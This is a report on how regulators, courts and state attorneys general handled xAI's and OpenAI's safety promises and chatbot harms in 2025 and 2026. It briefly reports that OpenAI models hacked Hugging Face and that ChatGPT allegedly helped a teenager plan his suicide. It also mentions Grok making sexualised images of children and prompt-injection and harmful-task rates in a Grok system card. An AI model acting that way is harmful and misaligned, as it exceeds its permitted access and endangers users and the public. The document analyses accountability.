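Ofcom was still investigating X nine months later. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), was updated on 14 October and records no finding of a breach and no fine. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had found a flaw in the site's age checks that had little to do with Grok, and it set aside the duties to protect children from legal pornography after getting X to fix the flaw.

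Ofcom must next decide whether it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law. If so, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

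### Broken promises and existing laws

The regulators acted because laws already covered the images. Ofcom described its job as judging whether sites had taken appropriate steps to protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content. That job did not include checking whether xAI had kept its word about a framework. X's remedy also followed the law, restricting the undressing of people in images only where it was illegal.

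The law also limited what Ofcom could do. The Online Safety Act covers X because users share content there, but it does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom said in a later update that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok app. Its powers over an image could therefore depend on where a user had made it.

The images would probably have appeared even if xAI had met its May deadline. Its August framework concentrates on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its model cards mostly report tests of the language model, but a separate tool, Grok Imagine, generates pictures. Publishing the framework on time and a complete model card would have given the public information about bioweapons and hacking, but very little about the risk of such images.

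Two of xAI's public statements relate more closely to the harm. In the August framework, xAI described its monitoring of Grok's public activity on X as a way of "rapidly responding" to risks. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, it said it used filters to reject requests involving child sexual abuse material. Weeks later, Grok was making sexualised images of children. A consumer-protection lawyer could ask whether these statements had misled anyone, as lawyers have in US cases over other chatbots. xAI could answer that the first statement concerned the much larger risks in the framework and that the second described filters on a different model. A claim based on the harm itself therefore looks far easier to prove.

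### xAI's later documentation

After Grok 4, xAI's model cards usually came much sooner:

| Model | Public release | Date on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | On or before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

xAI may have released Grok 4.5 without the transparency report that California's SB 53 by then required no later than deployment. *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the launch six days before the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI is a trading name that xAI adopted after Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it. The dates alone don't prove a violation, because xAI may have published an earlier version of the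 card or put the required information elsewhere. California is not known to have raised the matter.

The cards also let outsiders find results xAI did not emphasise. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), attackers who hid instructions in the material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time on the AgentDojo test, compared with 2% for Grok 4. On the AgentHarm test, the rate at which the model carried out harmful tasks rose from 14% to 30%. xAI printed the two models' honesty scores side by side, and Grok 4.20 did better on those, but it did not do the same for these two tests. The test conditions may have differed, and xAI judged overall that Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than its predecessors.

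The Grok 4.6 model card seems to have been on time, since it has the same date as SiliconANGLE's article *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). But xAI states that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, and the safety sections start on page 28. Five days later xAI corrected several results, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty, according to the changelog in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI deserves some credit for listing its corrections.

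xAI became more punctual with its framework too once a law set the date. xAI (2025) issued a renamed version on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2026) updated it on 30 June 2026 with terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Better timing did not win over the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In July 2026 it gave xAI a failing grade and moved it down from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

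As SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and several non-profits warned prospective buyers in a letter of "unpriced risks" at xAI. According to WIRED, they cited a report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety that January, and argued that SpaceX therefore faced a greater risk of lawsuits and regulation. They acknowledged some improvement, including an expanded agreement that let the US government test xAI's models before release.

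## Lawsuits over OpenAI's founding mission

While xAI was missing its own deadlines, Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, alleging that it had abandoned the mission he had helped fund. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. By then, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had used their authority over charities to get safety terms from OpenAI.

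### The founding papers and the Charter

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. According to the certificate, the technology "will benefit the public", OpenAI will "seek to open source" it (publish it for anyone to use), and OpenAI is not "organized for the private gain of any person". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, quoted these passages in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

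The certificate weakens the open-source promise by qualifying it with the words "when applicable". The original statement of purpose doesn't mention safety, although the founders had agreed by email that it "should be a first-class requirement".

The Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, goes much further. It declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also makes an unusual promise: if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

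A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, but the Charter was only a statement of principles. It was not part of the certificate, and no donor had signed it. Musk had left the board two months before it was published and had already made most of his donations, so he could hardly claim that the Charter was a condition of them.

OpenAI has since changed how it describes itself. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in its annual tax filings and found that the 2024 version had been cut to one sentence that didn't mention safety. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less concerned with future AGI and more with present-day politics. A charity can shorten the summary on a tax form without changing its legal purpose, so the new wording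 is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of any breach.

### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders, so the job of suing directors who stray from its purpose traditionally belongs to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

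California courts followed the same rule until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. The court wanted to supplement the attorney general's work without exposing charities to harassment by the general public. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery but had not hired anyone qualified to fill it.

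Unlike that donor, Musk had no written terms to enforce. Courthouse News reported that the judge had found no contract or gift document, only a series of emails. A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who shows an intention to create the trust. A gift to a hospital can create a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general use. Musk said he had given money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had simply given money to a charity.

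Musk had also sent much of the money through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to these charitable accounts can recommend where the money goes but no longer own it. In an October 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Musk did have standing. She relied partly on a 2012 restatement of American trust law that lists donors among those who may sue, and reasoned that barring everyone who gives through an intermediary would leave many charitable trusts unenforced. She left it to the trial to establish whether he had attached the conditions. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* explains that donors often still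 can't sue over how a charity uses their money.

### From 26 claims to two

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. By November he was making 26 claims, including racketeering and breaches of competition law.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. She wrote that the emails were "highly suggestive" but that whether they had created a trust was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also rejected a claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former board member, was still involved in the organisation, as Fortune (2025) explained.

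The ruling went partly against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), the judge agreed that using public money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered an early trial of the trust claim.

That August she dismissed the racketeering claims and let OpenAI countersue. OpenAI accused Musk of harassment and of making a "sham bid" for the company, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). OpenAI also subpoenaed its nonprofit critics during this stage of the case.

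Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before jury selection. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that this left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation. He also sought up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to him. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put the amount at $150 billion. Even the lower figure was about 3,500 times the roughly $38 million Musk had donated, which he argued had produced much of OpenAI's later value.

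### The evidence at trial

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's best documents were private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. That September, Musk emailed the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

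Brockman gave Musk similar assurances, but in November he wrote in his notes that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

The notes are damaging, but less conclusive than they seem. Someone who writes that a statement would be a lie may be planning to deceive, or may be explaining why they shouldn't make it. The judge wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive.

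OpenAI's later conduct gave Musk a stronger case. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. OpenAI called the subsidiary "capped-profit", but investors could collect more than $250 billion before any surplus went to the nonprofit. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the deal's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

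Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew this and had sued because he couldn't control the company, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). There was also evidence for this, including Musk's proposal in February 2018 to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow". He also had a commercial interest in the outcome, having founded xAI in 2023. A year before the trial, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the lawsuit had "always been about what's good for Elon" and his own AI company.

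Musk's proposal makes it harder to believe that he had always insisted on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, although his motive as a competitor doesn't make his claim false. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, but that was too strong given Brockman's notes.

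Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described the board's decision to dismiss him in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception, and Altman admitted that he had "told the occasional lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The testimony was relevant to whether the board could oversee its chief executive, but it didn't prove that Musk's donations had come with conditions.

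Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave the most useful evidence on safety. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Rosie Campbell's account of losing her AGI Readiness team suggested that OpenAI was less committed to safety than Kolter's testimony implied. Neither the judge nor the jury had to decide whether OpenAI was safe.

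### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The jury's finding was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed both claims, along with Musk's related claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach.

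The trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so he needed to show that he had not discovered the alleged breach, and had no reason to discover it, before August 2021. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the cap on profits. OpenAI answered that he had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019.

The documents seem to support the finding. Musk had received Altman's drafts, and in September 2020 he posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He also testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". His best reasons for claiming he found out later were the cap's size and the transfer of assets, but the jury evidently thought he had known enough to act sooner.

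Both sides mischaracterised the result. The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had unfairly profited. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk wrote on X that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No appeals court is known to have ruled by early December. His chances look poor, because appeals judges rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this jury's finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted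 in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, was also doubtful. The lawsuit also included a second set of claims, mostly about competition law, and OpenAI's counterclaims. A party usually can't appeal until the court has resolved every claim or entered a separate judgment on some of them.

### The attorneys general and the restructuring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit. He and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, were already investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI intended to remove the business from the nonprofit's control.

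Opponents of the plan took their objections to court and to the two officials. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Markov and Campbell, asked to file a brief in Musk's case. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used its unusual structure to recruit staff.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former employees, researchers and legal scholars, asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. OpenAI's founders had given it "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors", according to the coalition's *An Open Letter*. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, focused on whether the public would get full value for the charity's assets. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta, in response to a petition against the plan, that it "is and will remain fully compliant"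 with its legal obligations.

That same month OpenAI gave up the most controversial part of its restructuring plan. The nonprofit would keep control, and the business would become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The judge's warning in March about harm to the public may have contributed to the decision, but the attorneys general had more direct leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it went ahead.

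Bonta and Jennings used that leverage again on 5 September, when they wrote to OpenAI's board about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both involving ChatGPT users. They told the board that whatever safeguards existed had not worked, and pressed for answers about safety and governance. OpenAI had ignored some letters from members of Congress, but this one was harder to ignore.

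### The safety committee's powers

OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection the next day. The text of California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives or preserves several powers for the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can:

- oversee and review how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models;
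- require safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release;
- approve or block the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract that OpenAI must show the attorney general.

Kolter, the chair, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

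The committee's formal powers are strong, but it mostly had them already. The agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". It doesn't define "safety and security", so the company and the committee could disagree about which decisions need approval. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but doesn't need permission. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up.

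OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI's executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

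If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fine, so a judge's most likely remedy would be an order to comply. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general keeps all other legal rights, including the right to sue under other laws, as California did in a separate case in 2026. But the terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee or a nonprofit would find it hard to enforce them.

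The Charter also gained some legal weight. California requires the company to publish it, and Delaware's statement includes a commitment to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. But the promise to stop competing would still be very hard to enforce, because the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

### Results for Musk and the states

| | Musk's lawsuit | The attorneys general's reviews |
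|---|---|---|
| Right to act | In dispute until January 2026 | Established by state law |
| Start | Five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary | A year before the restructuring was complete |
| Evidence made public | Emails, private notes, sworn testimony | The agreed terms, but little of the evidence behind them |
| Effect on OpenAI's structure | No order | Continued nonprofit control and about 20 concessions |
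| Money | No damages | No penalty, but OpenAI may have to pay for future reviews |
| Finding on the mission | None | None |

The attorneys general got much more than Musk did, but they allowed the restructuring he wanted to undo. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. OpenAI argues that the better the business does, the more the foundation can spend on its mission, starting with $25 billion for areas including health. That's a real benefit, but the stake also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to let the business grow quickly.

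Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

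Kolter's testimony about the two delayed models is at least some evidence against Weissman. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that the nonprofit had no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. OpenAI also had not yet named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which it had agreed to do within a year of the restructuring. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards.

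The public learned only through Musk's trial that the committee had delayed models, and it still doesn't know which ones or why. The agreements require OpenAI to keep the attorney general informed, but they don't require the committee to publish its decisions.

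## Consumer-protection cases over chatbot harm

Besides supervising charities, state attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law. By early December 2026 at least eleven US states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT or misleading claims about its safety. Several of the lawsuits cite the 20% compute pledge, which outsiders could never check, so a judge may now consider it.

### How a deception claim works

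A deception case starts with something a company said about its product, or failed to mention. Under the Florida law used against OpenAI, the statement or omission must be "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", and it must leave that consumer worse off. The state doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was misled, as a Florida appeal court confirmed in a 2004 case against the hotel company Wyndham. A private plaintiff suing for fraud normally has to prove they relied on the statement.

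Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a rate of severe errors below 0.001% for the software it sold hospitals to summarise patients' records.

States can also allege that a practice is unfair. This requires serious harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits, but it does not require a false statement. Most of the suits against OpenAI allege both deception and unfairness.

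### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI's nonprofit, four related companies and Altman personally. His *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, four of them under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

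The main statements Florida objects to, and the facts it alleges against them, are these:

| OpenAI's claim | Florida's allegations |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave its Superalignment team 1–2% of its computing power instead of 20%, then dissolved the team |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing (Florida's paraphrase) | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week when it needed months, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |
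| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version did not check ages, and parental controls worked only if a family chose to link accounts |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | In a February study, people using AI diagnosed themselves no better than people without it |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and courts fined lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented |

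Florida also describes several deaths. Adam Raine, 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations in which, according to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT helped him plan his death. That month, a student killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. He had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and how his gun worked.

The statement about teenagers is probably the state's best target. It is fairly specific, and a parent might well let a child use ChatGPT because of it. OpenAI can respond that "helps" is not a guarantee, and it can point to its warnings. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida quotes that warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. The warning also shows that OpenAI disclosed the danger, though few parents read technical reports.

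Florida's complaint does not mention the system OpenAI began introducing in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18. That system weakens the charge that the company did nothing about age. Except when describing OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief", and many come from press reports.

The 1–2% figure comes from one of those reports, a New Yorker article from April 2026. It quotes a researcher who said most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Kahn's sources had said only that the share was far below 20%. Florida misstates the pledge by dating it to 2022 instead of July 2023. It also treats the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, so the 1–2% figure may understate how much of the promised compute the team received.

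Another weakness of the pledge in a consumer case is that hardly anyone can have chosen a chatbot because of it. Florida uses it as evidence that OpenAI's general assurances about safety were false, but does not list it among the specific deceptions it alleges. Florida's lawyers could still demand the internal compute records.

### What Florida wants and how OpenAI has responded

Florida asked the court for:

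- a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
- a permanent order against collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent;
- civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation;
- damages, including triple and punitive damages, and legal costs;
- a finding that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida are a public nuisance.

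The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The maximum would be $10 billion if a judge counted each of a million users as one violation, but counting advertisements instead could make the total negligible for OpenAI.

OpenAI first transferred the case to federal court, arguing that the suit raised questions of federal law (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, July 2026). In September, a federal judge returned it to state court, ruling that the consumer-protection claims did not belong in federal court even though one relied on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

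On 28 September, Florida sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). This went much further than the June complaint, which had not asked for limits on developing models. No court is known to have granted the request, and a state judge may well hesitate to restrict a company's research across the country under a law on trade practices.

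OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept those arguments, Florida could lose its product-liability claims but still win on its deception claims, because the advertisements are OpenAI's own statements.

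### From information orders to lawsuits

Regulators had been asking about chatbots for almost a year when Florida sued. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable if they knowingly harmed children. On 5 September, California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about user deaths. Six days later, the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and what they told parents.

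The FTC's orders required answers but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency can use such answers in a public report or to start an enforcement case, but as of early December 2026 it is not known to have done either. Its 2026 inquiry into safety incidents at AI developers is separate.

In December 2025 another group of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for safeguards, including independent audits, but the letter was not legally binding.

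The states began using their legal powers the following June, when New York served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on behalf of a coalition reported as 42 attorneys general. New York sought records on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that OpenAI was cooperating and took the concerns "seriously". The timing was awkward for the company, which had just filed confidentially to go public.

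British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article by the newsletter Platformer. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general. California and Oregon, which have Democratic attorneys general, sued in November. California accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported Oregon's suit in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.

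The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states treat the unfulfilled compute pledge, the largely abandoned nonprofit status and the age rating on OpenAI's app as part of a façade. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing.

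Because the states sued separately, they have nine chances, counting Florida's suit, to win a ruling against OpenAI. OpenAI must answer each suit, and the nine courts may interpret the same statements differently.

OpenAI responded that its protections for young people were better than those of many rivals and that "no system can be perfect". It called for rules covering the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The company says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor guide to use among the heaviest users, who figure in most of the reported harm.

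### Product changes and a private settlement

OpenAI made three notable changes for younger users after the first lawsuits and warnings:

- **September 2025:** it introduced parental controls, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.
- **January 2026:** it began estimating users' ages from how they use their accounts, with stricter settings for those it judges to be under 18.
- **August 2026:** it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

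The first change came soon after both a lawsuit and the letter from California and Delaware, so it's hard to say which mattered more. The third came after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena, but OpenAI had already been working on protections for teenagers for a year. Fortune reported in October that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

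The changes could help OpenAI in court, since many of the incidents in the October suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens. Improving a product doesn't excuse an earlier deception, but a judge may see less need for an emergency order.

Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, went further and banned users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company in Florida in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, in part under the same state law on deceptive practices. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, but did not publish the terms. The pressure of the lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, but the settlement came too late to have caused it.

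### Outcomes by early December 2026

| Action | Started | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FTC information orders to seven companies | September 2025 | No published findings or enforcement known |
| Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI | April 2026 | No charges known |
| Florida's civil suit | June 2026 | Pending in state court |
| 42-state investigation of OpenAI | June 2026 | Open |
| British Columbia's suit | September 2026 | Pending |
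| Suits by eight states | October 2026 | Pending |
| Suits by California and Oregon | November 2026 | Pending |
| Families' suits against Character Technologies | From October 2024 | Settled in January 2026, terms private |
| Dozens of private suits against OpenAI | From August 2025 | Mostly pending; many grouped together in California |

None of the government actions in the table has led to a fine, a settlement or a court order restricting OpenAI, but the suits are only weeks or months old. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), and they modeled their suits on the litigation against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Dozens of attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections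 for children. At the same pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in 2029. The coalition against Meta was much larger, which gave the company more reason to settle.

### Causation, speech and the limits of consumer law

To win penalties for deception, Florida needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead, but to win damages it must also prove that ChatGPT caused particular injuries. OpenAI will answer that a shooter made his own decision or that a suicidal teenager was already ill. Florida cites an MIT study in which the people who used ChatGPT most over four weeks were lonelier and saw others less, but this doesn't settle causation, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Logs of individual conversations are stronger evidence, although a jury would still have to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot.

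OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting argues that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Garcia's case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before an appeals court could review the question. The deception claims are stronger here too, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

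A further defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields companies from liability for what users publish on their platforms. It fits a chatbot poorly because ChatGPT composes its own answers and OpenAI writes its own advertisements. British Columbia's suit may avoid both American defences, since Canadian courts apply different law.

Even a complete victory for the states would leave most of the risks in the Seoul commitments unaddressed. Consumer law protects people who buy or use a product from being misled about it. Someone killed in an attack with an AI-designed virus may never have used the model or read anything about its safety. The October suits cite OpenAI's models that hacked Hugging Face in an attempt to extend the law toward such harms, and Iowa separately makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. A court might accept that as an unfair practice, but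 it is very different from an advertisement aimed at parents.

A company can also comply with a deception order without changing its product. If a court rules that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is misleading, OpenAI can make ChatGPT safer or stop saying it. The unfairness and nuisance claims matter because they could let a judge order changes to the product itself.

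## GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged breach of California's transparency law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Unlike consumer law, it applies whether or not any customer has read them. In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by not applying required safeguards to a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this. The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's framework, and whether the company had good enough grounds to conclude that the model could not work alone for long periods.

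### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large developers, but some apply to every "frontier developer", whatever its revenues, that has trained or started to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold, and affiliates' revenues count towards the $500 million that makes a developer large. The main duties are these:

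| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Always, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any materially changed framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments and the results | No later than deployment |
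| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large developers | Always |

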